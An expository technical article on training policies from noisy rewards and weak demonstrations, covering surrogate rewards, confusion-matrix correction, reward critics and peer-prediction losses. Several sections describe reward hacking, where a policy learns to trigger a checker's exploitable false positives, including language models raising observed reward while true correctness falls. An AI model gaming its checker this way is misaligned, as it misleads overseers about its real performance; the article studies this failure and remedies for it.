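# Learning Policies from Noisy Rewards and Weak Demonstrations, and the Risk of Overfitting to the Supervisor

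## Rewards, demonstrations and the ways a learner can overfit them

Policy learning is the part of machine learning that trains programs to act, such as by steering a robot arm or writing an answer to a question. The program, or agent, starts out acting badly and improves using a signal from a supervisor, which may be a reward function, a person giving demonstrations, another model or an automatic checker. These signals contain errors, and those from cheaper supervisors usually contain more. An agent overfits to its supervisor when it matches a faulty signal more closely but gets worse at the intended task.

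At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. Its policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later ones counted for less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the end of 15 steps is worth 0.86. Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so the goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes. When a language model answers a question, the episode has one step, in which the question is the state, the whole answer is the action, and a single reward arrives at the end.

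### Two ways to supervise

Reinforcement learning raises the expected return directly, by following the policy gradient:

∇ E[G] = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the parameters so that a quantity rises fastest, and Gₜ is the return from step t onward. The agent acts, and each action it took is then made more probable in proportion to the return that followed. Most implementations first subtract a baseline, such as the average return, so that better-than-average actions become more probable and worse-than-average ones less probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the proof to Williams (1992) and to Sutton and colleagues (2000), and notes that the formula contains nothing about how the environment works, so sampled episodes are enough to estimate it.

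The formula also contains nothing about what the designer wanted. The designer has in mind a true reward, r, but the agent receives an observed reward, r̃, which may differ from it. Training with r̃ in the formula increases the expected observed reward, whether the true reward rises or falls.

Behavioural cloning does without rewards. A demonstrator performs the task, and the developer records which action the demonstrator took in which state. The usual arrangement, as Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes it, is teleoperation: a person drives the robot or game character by joystick or keyboard while the computer stores the pairs. Training then chooses the policy that maximises

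E[ log π(a | s) ], averaged over the demonstrated pairs (s, a),

which is to say the policy under which the demonstrator's choices look most probable. The logarithm makes confident disagreement expensive. A policy that gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9 pays a loss of about 0.1; one that gives it 0.01 pays 4.6. So a single wrong demonstration pulls hardest on a policy that was already sure of the right action.

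The cloning and reinforcement learning objectives are similar in that both push up the log-probability of actions. Cloning takes those actions from a fixed record of somebody else's behaviour and weights them equally, while reinforcement learning takes them from the policy itself and weights each one according to the reward.

Accurate rewards and good demonstrations are hard to obtain. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) give some reasons in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*: a robot's sensors respond to temperature and lighting as well as to the task, human instructors disagree about the same behaviour, and demonstrators have limited resources. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observe in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that, for language models, an always-correct checker is often too expensive to run during training, or nobody knows how to build one.

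Developers therefore use cheaper substitutes for both rewards and demonstrations. For the reward, they replace the human reader with a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this replacement of costly human labelling with automatic checks. Such a program may well mark 0.5 wrong because the key has 1/2, an example from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors. For demonstrations, developers use recordings of a half-trained agent, which cost almost nothing but contain many bad moves.

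### A reward with two error rates

Suppose the true reward is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The simplest model of a faulty supervisor has two error rates. The false positive rate, FP, is the share of bad outcomes that receive a 1. The false negative rate, FN, is the share of good outcomes that receive a 0. For now, we assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the outcome is good or bad.

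A bad outcome then earns FP on average, and a good outcome earns 1 − FN. Since r takes only the values 0 and 1, a straight line passes through both points:

E[r̃ | r] = FP + (1 − FP − FN) · r = FP + J · r

The slope J = 1 − FP − FN is the difference between how often the supervisor rewards good outcomes and how often it rewards bad ones. Statisticians call it Youden's index.

If the false positive rate is 0.1 and the false negative rate is 0.2, bad outcomes earn 0.1 on average, good ones earn 0.8, and J is 0.7. A policy that succeeds half the time has an expected observed reward of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45. If it improves to 60 percent, the expected observed reward rises to 0.52. The supervisor's errors shrink a 0.10 gain in success rate to a 0.07 gain in observed reward, but the better policy still scores higher, and the best policy still scores highest.

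The added constant usually does no harm, because a baseline subtracts it. When a language model writes several answers to the same question and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average, the 0.1 is in both the answer's expected reward and the average, so it cancels. The constant can do harm in games where the agent's own play determines how long an episode lasts. A false positive rate of 0.1 at every step then adds a small expected reward for each step the agent stays in the game, and a policy can collect more reward by stalling.

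The shrinkage weakens the signal, but the scatter in the rewards remains, so the learner needs more samples to tell which actions are better. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a learning rule they designed, the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to 1/J². Ignoring constants, that is a factor of at most about 2 at J = 0.7 and 100 at J = 0.1.

J can also be negative, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) interprets its sign as the direction of learning. The signal is perfect at J = 1 and carries no information at J = 0. For example, a checker that rewards 40 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad ones has a false positive rate of 0.4 and a false negative rate of 0.6, so J is 0 and no amount of training on it favours the good answers. When J is negative, the supervisor rewards bad outcomes more often than good ones, and the gradient favours the bad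 ones.

For demonstrations, Wang and colleagues use a table in place of the two rates. For each action the expert would have taken, the table gives the probability that the weak demonstrator took each of the other actions instead. They too assume that these probabilities depend on the state only through the expert's action.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The whole calculation depends on that assumption, and real supervisors often violate it. An error is random if its probability, given the true reward or the correct action, does not depend on the situation or on what the policy did. It is systematic if that probability depends on some property of either. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for the reward to reinforce that behavior.

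A case from online homework illustrates all three. In 2020 a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles got 50 out of 100 for his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online school platform. The mark came back less than a second after he submitted his answers, according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, and his mother, the historian Dana Simmons, realised that a program had graded them. By trial and error she worked out that it looked for keywords. The Independent quotes her method: two full sentences, then "a word salad of all possibly applicable keywords". This earned 100 percent on every assignment, and she said her son went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reports that other pupils got perfect scores by pasting the question into the answer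 box.

If the software had garbled one mark in twenty at random, no style of answer would have been more or less likely to be affected. A grader that fails a correct answer for using a synonym makes a systematic error, but a false negative. This is unfair to the pupil, who can avoid it by using the expected word, but it doesn't give anyone credit for not knowing the answer. The word salad is exploitable because it gets full marks despite being wrong, and any pupil can type one. If the grader had also given full marks to a particular string of forty random letters, that flaw would have been just as bad in principle, but it would have had no effect because no pupil would ever have typed the string.

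The distinction matters for J because the two rates stay constant throughout training under random errors but change under systematic ones. Egashira and colleagues stress that the policy can learn to trigger a systematic error or to avoid it. Suppose a checker's only mistake is to accept any wrong answer containing a certain word, and 1 percent of wrong answers contain it at the start. The false positive rate is 0.01 and J is 0.99, which is nearly perfect. If training brings the word into every answer, the false positive rate rises to 1 and J falls to 0, even though the checker has not changed. An error rate measured before training therefore depends on both the checker and the policy at that time.

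### Three things that go by the name of overfitting

"Overfitting to the supervisor" covers at least three different failures, and a remedy for one of them can be useless against another.

One way to overfit is to memorise chance errors in a finite dataset, which is what statisticians usually mean by the term. If a demonstrator makes a mistake in one state, a large network has enough capacity to memorise that example and learn the mistake as the correct action there. Wang and colleagues warn that deep networks do this easily with weak supervision. It can also happen with rewards, when training repeatedly uses the same questions with the same errors in the answer key.

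More data prevents memorisation because random errors don't follow a consistent pattern. Suppose there are two possible actions and the demonstrator picks the wrong one at random 30 percent of the time. From a single demonstration, the learner learns the wrong action with probability 0.3. With five demonstrations of the same state, the wrong action has the majority about 16 percent of the time, and with 25, less than 2 percent. Networks rarely see the identical state 25 times, but similar states have the same effect as long as the network generalises between them. However, matching the demonstrator's own action frequencies maximises the cloning objective, so a clone with unlimited data that samples its actions from π will still err 30 percent of the time. To recover the expert's choice, it has to take the most probable action.

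A learner can also fail by faithfully copying a consistent error. If the demonstrator always brakes too late on wet roads, ten thousand more wet-road recordings will only train the clone to reproduce the late braking more accurately. This is not overfitting in the statistical sense, because the policy does well on fresh recordings of the same demonstrator and improves with more data. Testing on those recordings would quickly expose memorised slips, but exposing the late braking requires a test marked by someone other than the demonstrator.

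In the last failure, the word salad, the policy moves towards errors because they are rewarded. This requires a learner that generates its own data. A clone trained on a fixed record can copy a demonstrator's mistakes, but it cannot search for situations that would have fooled the demonstrator. Policy gradient training can do so without any intention in the system. The agent happens to produce a wrong answer that is rewarded, the update makes such answers more probable, and the next batch contains more of them, so they carry more weight in the next update.

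Observed reward can rise steadily while true reward falls. Suppose a checker accepts 50 of 100 answers before training, of which 45 are right, and 80 of 100 after training, of which 30 are right. The observed reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.80, but the true reward has fallen from 0.45 to 0.30. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give the general condition for an idealised learner and a fixed checker that never rejects a right answer. Correctness falls whenever the loss from a smaller share of accepted answers being right outweighs the gain from more answers being accepted.

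More data does not help here, and not only because consistent errors repeat. Moya and colleagues compare two worlds with the same checker, one in which every answer it accepts is right and another in which some accepted answers are wrong. The checker gives the same marks in both, so training produces the same records with the same probabilities. No method that uses only those records can tell the worlds apart, however long it runs. Nor can it guarantee to make wrong answers rarer without giving up right ones, because an update that does so in one world can do the reverse in another. This is a worst-case result, and a developer who already knows that empty answers are always wrong can rule out many of the worlds. But that knowledge has to come from outside the checker, as does the remedy Moya and colleagues propose, which is to audit some of the accepted answers for correctness.

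A common precaution is to restrain the policy and leave the supervisor unchanged. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy π from a reference policy π₀ is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours outputs that are rare under π₀. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, usually with the policy from before training as the reference, so a move towards an output is worthwhile only if the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. This can keep a policy from moving far to exploit a checker's mistakes, but it penalises an equally large move towards right answers just as much. Moya and colleagues show that their limit also applies to this method, because its only inputs are the policy and the checker.

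## Randomly flipped rewards in control and Atari games

A KL penalty restrains the policy without changing the reward. A developer who knows how often the reward is wrong can instead correct it before the agent learns from it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, first circulated in 2018, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) worked out how to do this for random errors and tested the method on two control tasks and seven Atari games. These environments have accurate rewards, so the experimenters flipped some on purpose, trained agents on the result and then measured the true score.

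### Inverting the confusion matrix

Their description of the errors is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true reward level and a column for each observed one. Each entry is the probability of observing the column's level when the row's level is the true one. With a bad level r₋ and a good level r₊, the error rates FP and FN fill the whole table:

| | observed r₋ | observed r₊ |
|---|---|---|
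| true r₋ | 1 − FP | FP |
| true r₊ | FN | 1 − FN |

The agent then learns from a surrogate reward, which is r̂₊ whenever it observes r₊ and r̂₋ whenever it observes r₋. These two numbers have to give the right average in both rows:

FP · r̂₊ + (1 − FP) · r̂₋ = r₋

(1 − FN) · r̂₊ + FN · r̂₋ = r₊

Solving the pair of equations amounts to inverting the matrix, and gives

r̂₊ = [(1 − FP) · r₊ − FN · r₋] / J

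r̂₋ = [(1 − FN) · r₋ − FP · r₊] / J

where J = 1 − FP − FN is the determinant of the matrix. To check the result for a good outcome, put both values into the second equation. The r₋ terms are −(1 − FN) · FN and FN · (1 − FN), which cancel. The r₊ terms add up to (1 − FN)(1 − FP) − FN · FP, which equals J, and dividing by J leaves r₊. The bad outcome works the same way. So the surrogate is unbiased: its average, given the true reward, is the true reward. The proof makes no use of how often good outcomes occur, so the developer needs to know only the error rates.

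Suppose the rewards are +1 and −1 and the supervisor flips 40 percent of each. Then J is 0.2, and the surrogate rewards are r̂₊ = (0.6 + 0.4) / 0.2 = 5 and r̂₋ = −5. When the true reward is +1, the surrogate is +5 six times in ten and −5 four times in ten, so it averages 1, the true reward. The observed reward averages 0.2, with a variance of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The surrogate's variance is 25 − 1 = 24, which is 25 times as large.

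Here the correction only multiplies every reward by five. The gap between good and bad outcomes grows from 0.4 to 2, but the scatter grows by the same factor, so the agent needs just as many samples to tell them apart. With two reward levels, the correction only subtracts a constant and divides by J. For rewards of 0 and 1 it is r̂ = (r̃ − FP) / J, which Cai and colleagues apply to language models. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) derives a similar correction for agents that operate a computer. *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the surrogate to teams of agents, where it again removes the bias and raises the variance. To limit the variance, Wang, Liu and Li suggest blending the surrogate with the uncorrected reward.

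With more than two reward levels, the surrogate rewards are C⁻¹R, where C is the confusion matrix and R is the vector of those levels. Continuous rewards first have to be divided into intervals. Narrower intervals lose less detail but make the matrix larger and harder to estimate.

### What the guarantees assume

The convergence proofs are for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the best next action. With surrogate rewards and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, Q-learning converges to the correct values with probability 1.

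For the number of samples, Wang, Liu and Li analyse a version that learns in T rounds. To bring the value of every state within ε of the best achievable, with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at most on the order of

|S||A|T / (ε² (1 − γ)² det(C)²) · log(|S||A|T / δ)

samples, where |S| and |A| count the states and actions. Only det(C) depends on the noise. With two levels it equals J, so 40 percent flips multiply the bound by 25.

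The bound assumes a finite number of states, bounded rewards and a known, invertible matrix. It also assumes a simulator that the learner can query about any action in any state, so the learner never has to reach a state before trying actions there. If the error rates differ between states, the method still works with a separate matrix for each state, and the bound depends on the smallest determinant among these matrices.

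The errors must also be random. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) let an adversary change a small fraction of the rewards in any way, and proved that this can cause arbitrarily large errors in ordinary Q-learning. Their version uses the history of rewards to compute its updates, which leaves only a small error that grows with the corrupted fraction. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies the same problem for asynchronous Q-learning.

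### Estimating the matrix

Outside an experiment, nobody hands the developer a confusion matrix. Wang, Liu and Li estimate one during training, with no access to true rewards:

1. Start with a matrix that assumes no errors.
2. For each pair of state and action, store the rewards observed there.
3. Once there are enough, take the most common reward for each pair as its true reward.
4. Across all pairs, count how often each observed level occurred where the vote gave each true level. The resulting shares are the new matrix.
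5. Invert it, train on the surrogates, and repeat as more rewards arrive.

If an action in some state has earned +1 seven times and −1 three times, the majority vote treats +1 as the true reward and the three −1 rewards as false negatives.

This requires the true rewards to be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always earns the same amount. Suppose one slot machine pays out 70 percent of the time and its meter records every payout, while another always pays out but its meter misses 30 percent of payouts. Only the second meter needs correcting, but the two machines' records look the same, no matter how many plays are counted.

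The vote also requires repeat visits to each state, which become scarce as the number of states grows. The experimenters sorted the continuous states into 80 cells for CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 16,000 for Pendulum, in which the agent has to hold a pendulum upright. An Atari screen rarely recurs exactly, so they treated each batch of 32 neighbouring frames as one state and kept only the latest 1,000 such states. This fix is crude, because the zeros in a batch can outvote a single point the agent scores, and the estimator then counts that real reward as an error.

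### Scores with and without the correction

CartPole gives a reward of +1 for every step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed, so the score is the number of steps survived. The experimenters changed some of these rewards to −1. The table shows scores for Q-learning and for dueling DQN, a related method that uses a neural network, each averaged over three training runs.

| Rewards flipped | Algorithm | Observed reward | Surrogate, known matrix | Surrogate, estimated matrix |
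|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Q-learning | 170.0 | 165.8 | 181.9 |
| 10% | Dueling DQN | 187.8 | 181.4 | 185.6 |
| 30% | Q-learning | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 |
| 30% | Dueling DQN | 168.6 | 198.7 | 200.0 |
| 70% | Q-learning | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
| 70% | Dueling DQN | 11.8 | 195.2 | 191.3 |

With 10 percent of rewards flipped, the correction made no consistent difference, and gaps of a few points mean little with three runs per score. At 30 percent, it helped both algorithms. At 70 percent, the uncorrected agents collapsed because each step earned 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the best policy under the observed reward was to drop the pole at once. Averaging the observed rewards reduced their variance but left their mean at −0.4, so dueling DQN still scored only 14.7 with this change.

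The good scores with an estimated matrix at 70 percent are puzzling, because most observed rewards are then −1 and the vote should give −1 as the true reward. Something beyond the procedure as described must have produced those scores, so they are weak evidence that the estimator works when most rewards are wrong.

On Pendulum, where scores closer to zero are better, the NAF algorithm scored −4.52 with 30 percent noise, −1.15 with the known matrix and −1.36 with an estimated one.

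For Atari the experimenters used PPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. They report that the estimated correction raised average scores on five games by 84.6 percent at 10 percent noise and by 80.8 percent at 30 percent. The second figure is the rise in the five games' summed scores, and 70 percent of that rise comes from Carnival, where the score went from 920 to 4,094. The correction made almost no difference in Phoenix (2,600 without it, 2,589 with it), and in Seaquest the score fell from 409 to 262. Even correction with a known matrix did not always help, lowering the score in Alien from 1,835 to 1,737 at 10 percent noise.

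J also does not distinguish false positives from false negatives, and the difference matters when successes are rare. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a false positive rate of 0.2 with no false negatives makes about 20 of every 21 rewards false. With the rates swapped, J is still 0.8, but every reward is genuine and one in five successes goes unrewarded. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested flips in each direction on a goal-reaching task and found that false positives slowed learning far more. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for agents whose rewards come from a model that compares images with written instructions, and adds that false positives are the more common error there.

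### Correcting a reward by where the agent earned it

The surrogate depends only on the observed reward, so a +1 becomes +5 whether the agent earned it in a state where +1 is normal or in one where it almost never occurs. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) use this context by training a second network, the reward critic, to predict the observed reward from the state, the action and the next state.

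The method divides the reward range into intervals and assumes that an error moves a reward by a whole number of intervals. The critic predicts how likely the true reward is to fall in each interval, and the method shifts the observed reward into the most likely one. Suppose the intervals are one unit wide, the true reward is 3.4 and an error turns it into 7.4. If the critic gives the highest probability to the interval from 3 to 4, the method subtracts four and recovers 3.4 exactly. This works like the majority vote, except that a network pools similar states, so no state has to recur. The method also removes the scatter that the surrogate would magnify.

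Early in training, good rewards are rare, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the common bad ones everywhere. Chen and colleagues therefore penalize a prediction more the further its interval is from the observed one. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, this penalty raised the average score from 852 to 2,127. A more general version also works out the number of intervals by training several critics and finding where finer intervals stop increasing the prediction loss.

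The experiments used four simulated robots, with 6, 10 or 16 intervals and 10 to 70 percent of rewards displaced. This gave 48 settings, each run 50 times. Both versions came first, or within 5 percent of first, in 44 settings. The best rival method did so in 11 or 12. On HalfCheetah with ten intervals and half the rewards displaced, plain PPO scored 948 and the general version scored 2,259, compared with 2,621 for PPO on clean rewards.

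The method requires the true interval to remain the most common one. With 70 percent of rewards displaced among 16 intervals, the general version still scored 2,054 on HalfCheetah. It scored 540 with only six intervals, where the displaced rewards were concentrated in fewer places. Its advantage was slight under noise that did not move rewards by whole intervals.

The same experiments independently tested the surrogate reward, which did badly in places. On a walking robot, PPO using the surrogate with the true matrix scored below plain PPO in all twelve settings. In a version of CartPole with longer episodes, using the surrogate with the true matrix lowered the score from 394 to 264 at 10 percent noise but raised it from 278 to 352 at 30 percent. Tuning may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues left the surrogate's scaling factor at 1 for the robots because choosing it well requires the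 true rewards.

### When the best policy changes

With two reward levels and random flips, the average observed reward at each step is a constant c plus J times the true reward. Over an episode of n steps the expected total is

c · n + J · (true total)

If every episode has the same length, c · n is the same for all policies, so the best policy still scores highest as long as J is above zero. Correcting the reward therefore doesn't change which policy is best, but it can help the agent reach that policy faster or more steadily. The peer-agent method, which needs no matrix, relies on the same fact.

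When episodes vary in length, the constant that noise adds to the expected reward can change which policy scores higher. In a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, with both error rates at 0.1 and no discounting, a policy that leaves on the tenth step would have an expected return of 1.8, from 0.1 for each of the first nine steps and 0.9 at the exit. A policy that wanders until a 200-step limit would have an expected return of 20. The surrogate reward removes the constant only if the error rates are accurate. If the developer sets the false positive rate to 0.09, each step that doesn't reach the exit still adds about 0.012, so the expected return is about 2.5 for wandering and 1.1 for leaving.

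*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this pull towards longer episodes survival bias, and the opposite pull, as in CartPole at 70 percent, termination bias. The paper concerns agents whose reward comes from a network trained to distinguish their behaviour from an expert's. For such agents, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that stopping has its own value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for rewards inferred from people's choices between clips of equal length. If people choose by the summed reward in each clip, their choices may not identify the right reward function when episodes vary in length, because a constant added to every step's reward cancels out of each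 comparison.

With more than two reward levels, noise can also change which policy is best, even in episodes of fixed length. If the levels are 0, 8 and 10, and the only error is that 30 percent of tens appear as zeros, a ten averages 7 and the agent prefers an eight. The correction is essential here because it replaces each observed ten with a surrogate reward of 10 / 0.7, or about 14.3, which brings the average back to 10. Noise that raises only the low rewards can have a similar effect. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains simulated robots with this kind of noise, adding a random amount to every reward at or below zero and leaving positive rewards unchanged.

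Adding a constant to every reward can make the best policy harder to learn, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. For tasks that never end, *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding c to every reward adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every state. At γ = 0.99, a shift of 1 adds 100, and the learner has to estimate that 100 accurately before it can detect small differences between actions. This may partly explain why SAC, a standard control algorithm, did worse on HalfCheetah when *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added noise with an average of 1, though the paper attributes the drop to the unevenness of the noise. Naik and colleagues subtract a running average of the rewards, and *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports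 that a version of this entirely removes the harm from a large shift. The method is meant for tasks without episodes. CartPole has episodes and a true reward of +1 at every step, so subtracting the average would make every reward zero and leave the learner no signal.

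## Penalising agreement with the supervisor: the peer-agent method

The surrogate reward requires the error rates, which a developer seldom knows. Wang and colleagues object that estimating them is inefficient when there are many states and actions, and that mistakes in the estimate build up over a sequence of decisions. Their method, PeerPL, needs no error rates and works with demonstrations as well as rewards. It gives a policy credit for agreeing with the supervisor's signals, and takes some away for agreeing with the same signals after they have been shuffled and matched to unrelated situations.

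The idea comes from economics, where the problem was how to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check.

### Paying for answers nobody can check

Suppose a company hires two people to label photos as safe or unsafe and has no correct labels to check their answers against. It could pay them whenever their answers match, a scheme that *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement. But then both workers can collect full pay by answering "safe" every time without looking at the photos.

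Research on better payment rules is called peer prediction. An early rule by Miller and colleagues (2005) worked only if the designer knew in advance how the participants' observations were correlated. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) removed this requirement for questions with two possible answers by using several tasks at once. Their rule pays for agreement on the same photo and subtracts agreement between one worker's answer on one photo and the other's answer on a different photo. The lazy pair always agree in both comparisons, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If 90 percent of photos are safe and both workers look carefully and never err, they agree on every shared photo and on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of mismatched pairs, so they earn 0.18 per photo. The rule assumes that the workers' answers are positively correlated, as *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) points out.

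*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) extends this to any finite number of answers with the correlated agreement mechanism. For each pair of answers, the mechanism takes the probability that two people give them on the same task and subtracts the product of the answers' separate probabilities. If the difference is positive, the pair counts as agreement. In a five-star rating, for example, a four and a five may count as agreement because they occur together more often than they would by chance. The designer needs to know only the signs of these differences.

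This is a weakness when two answers have the same signs throughout, because a participant can then swap one for the other and earn just as much. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) therefore makes strict truthfulness conditional on no two rows and no two columns of the table of signs being identical. Without that condition, Shnayder and colleagues still guarantee that no strategies pay more in equilibrium than honest reporting, and that answering without looking at the task pays strictly less. They also describe a version that learns the signs from the reports, given enough tasks.

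### A loss function for mislabelled data

Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, replaced one of the workers with a classifier and the other with a set of noisy labels. For each training example n, their method draws two other examples, j and k, at random, and the classifier f minimises

ℓ(f(xₙ), ỹₙ) − ℓ(f(xⱼ), ỹₖ)

where x is an input, ỹ is its noisy label and ℓ is an ordinary loss. The second term pairs the prediction for one example with the label of another.

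Suppose half of a set of photos show a cat, and an annotator misses 60 percent of the cats and reports a cat in 10 percent of the other photos. A perfect classifier agrees with the annotator on 40 percent of the cat photos and 90 percent of the rest, which is 65 percent overall. A classifier that always answers "no cat" agrees on 75 percent, so plain training favours it. On mismatched pairs, the perfect classifier agrees 50 percent of the time and the constant one 75 percent. Subtracting these rates from the overall agreement rates leaves 0.15 for the perfect classifier and 0 for the constant one. More than half of the labels on cat photos are wrong, so a majority vote among them would also give the wrong answer.

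The algebra behind this is short. With labels +1 and −1, and FP and FN as the error rates, the expected loss on noisy labels is

E[ℓ(f(x), ỹ)] = J · E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + E[FP · ℓ(f(x), +1) + FN · ℓ(f(x), −1)]

The last term depends on the prediction but not on the true label, so shuffling the labels leaves it unchanged. It therefore appears in both parts of the peer loss and cancels, so the expected peer loss on noisy labels is J times its value on clean labels. For two labels, the method only requires J to be positive, meaning that the annotator's labels are positively correlated with the correct ones. If J is negative, minimising the peer loss favours the wrong labels.

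Random errors in a two-level reward add the same constant whichever action the agent takes, but errors in labels add a term that changes with the prediction. In the cat example, that term pushes the classifier towards "no cat", a bias that the peer term can remove.

The guarantee is weaker when one class is more common. Liu and Guo show that minimising the peer version of the simplest loss, which counts mistakes, minimises the sum of the error rates in the two classes. Suppose 1 percent of patients are ill. A test that misses 20 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy patients has a sum of 0.25. A test that calls everyone healthy has a sum of 1, but it is wrong about only 1 percent of patients, compared with just over 5 percent for the first test. Minimising the peer loss therefore selects the first test, even though the second is more accurate. This can lower accuracy by at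 most the difference between the class shares, but for a 90 to 10 split that is 80 percentage points, so the bound guarantees very little.

Putting a weight α on the peer term fixes this, if the weight is

α* = 1 − J · (p₊ − p₋) / (p̃₊ − p̃₋)

where p₊ and p₋ are the true shares of the two labels and p̃₊ and p̃₋ are their shares among the noisy labels. But computing α* requires the error rates, so the method is free of them only for balanced classes. Liu and Guo suggest tuning the weight on held-out data, and they did this with noisy labels. When the classes are unequal but the two error rates are the same, α* is 0, so the best penalty is none.

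They trained a two-layer network on ten small public datasets and averaged the results over eight runs. These are some of the accuracies on clean test labels, in percent, after balancing the classes. The surrogate loss, a correction like the surrogate reward, used the true error rates.

| Dataset | FP, FN | Plain network | Surrogate loss | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 10%, 30% | 81.1 | 87.8 | 91.9 |
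| Splice | 40%, 40% | 62.6 | 75.4 | 81.9 |
| Diabetes | 10%, 30% | 75.6 | 78.0 | 83.3 |
| Diabetes | 40%, 40% | 55.1 | 64.5 | 71.9 |
| Image | 20%, 40% | 83.2 | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Image | 40%, 40% | 73.2 | 72.0 | 74.1 |

The peer loss was less reliable without balancing. On Diabetes at 40 percent noise in both directions, it scored 65.1, below the surrogate's 68.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, it raised accuracy from 86.67 to 87.72 percent when 20 percent of labels were wrong, and from 82.09 to 83.81 percent when 40 percent were wrong.

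The rows with 40 percent noise in both directions are odd. In a balanced dataset, any prediction matches a randomly chosen label half the time. If the loss counts mistakes, the peer term therefore averages one half for every classifier and cannot change which one is best, yet accuracy on Splice rose by 19 points.

The training loss may explain this. Cross-entropy, like the cloning objective, has its largest gradient when a confident prediction contradicts the label. If a network already gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its log-odds has size 0.01 for a correctly labelled example and 0.99, in the opposite direction, for a mislabelled one. It takes 99 correct labels to balance one wrong label, so the network gradually memorises the wrong one. With balanced classes and the peer term subtracted at full weight, the loss becomes linear in the log-odds, and every example's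 gradient has size 0.5 however confident the network is. At half weight, the gradients are about 0.25 for correct labels and 0.75 for wrong ones. The more numerous correct labels can then outweigh the wrong ones, provided that similar examples share the network's parameters. This fits the Splice training curves, where Liu and Guo report that the peer loss prevented overfitting.

### The peer reward

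Wang and colleagues treat the supervisor as the peer agent. Let Eva stand for how well a policy fits a supervision signal ỹ in a given state and action. The policy then maximises

E[Eva((sᵢ, aᵢ), ỹᵢ)] − ξ · E[Eva((sⱼ, aⱼ), ỹₖ)]

The first expectation is over signals paired with the situations where they arose. The second pairs the situation from sample j with the signal from sample k. The weight ξ ≥ 0 sets the size of the penalty.

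For Q-learning, the method reduces to a change in the reward:

r̃_peer(s, a) = r̃(s, a) − ξ · r̃′

where r̃′ is an observed reward drawn at random from other states and actions. Lemma 1 of the paper says that, with two reward levels, ξ = 1 and J above zero,

E[r̃_peer(s, a)] = J · E[r(s, a)] + constant

The proof takes one line. The errors add the same constant to the observed reward and to the random draw, so subtracting the draw cancels the constant and leaves J(r − m), where m is the average true reward among the draws.

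In the maze of the previous section, error rates of 0.1 in both directions made the observed reward favour wandering for 200 steps. If one in a hundred of the randomly drawn rewards comes from an exit, the expected peer reward is −0.008 for each ordinary step and 0.792 for the exit. Leaving on the tenth step then has an expected return of 0.72, compared with −1.6 for wandering, so the penalty restores the correct ranking without requiring knowledge of the error rates.

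Wang and colleagues use Lemma 1 to prove that Q-learning with the peer reward converges to the best policy with probability 1. But the raw observed reward also has the form given in the lemma, so in the theorem's setting the same conclusion holds without the penalty. For two-level rewards, then, the theorem shows that the peer term does no harm in the long run, not that it helps.

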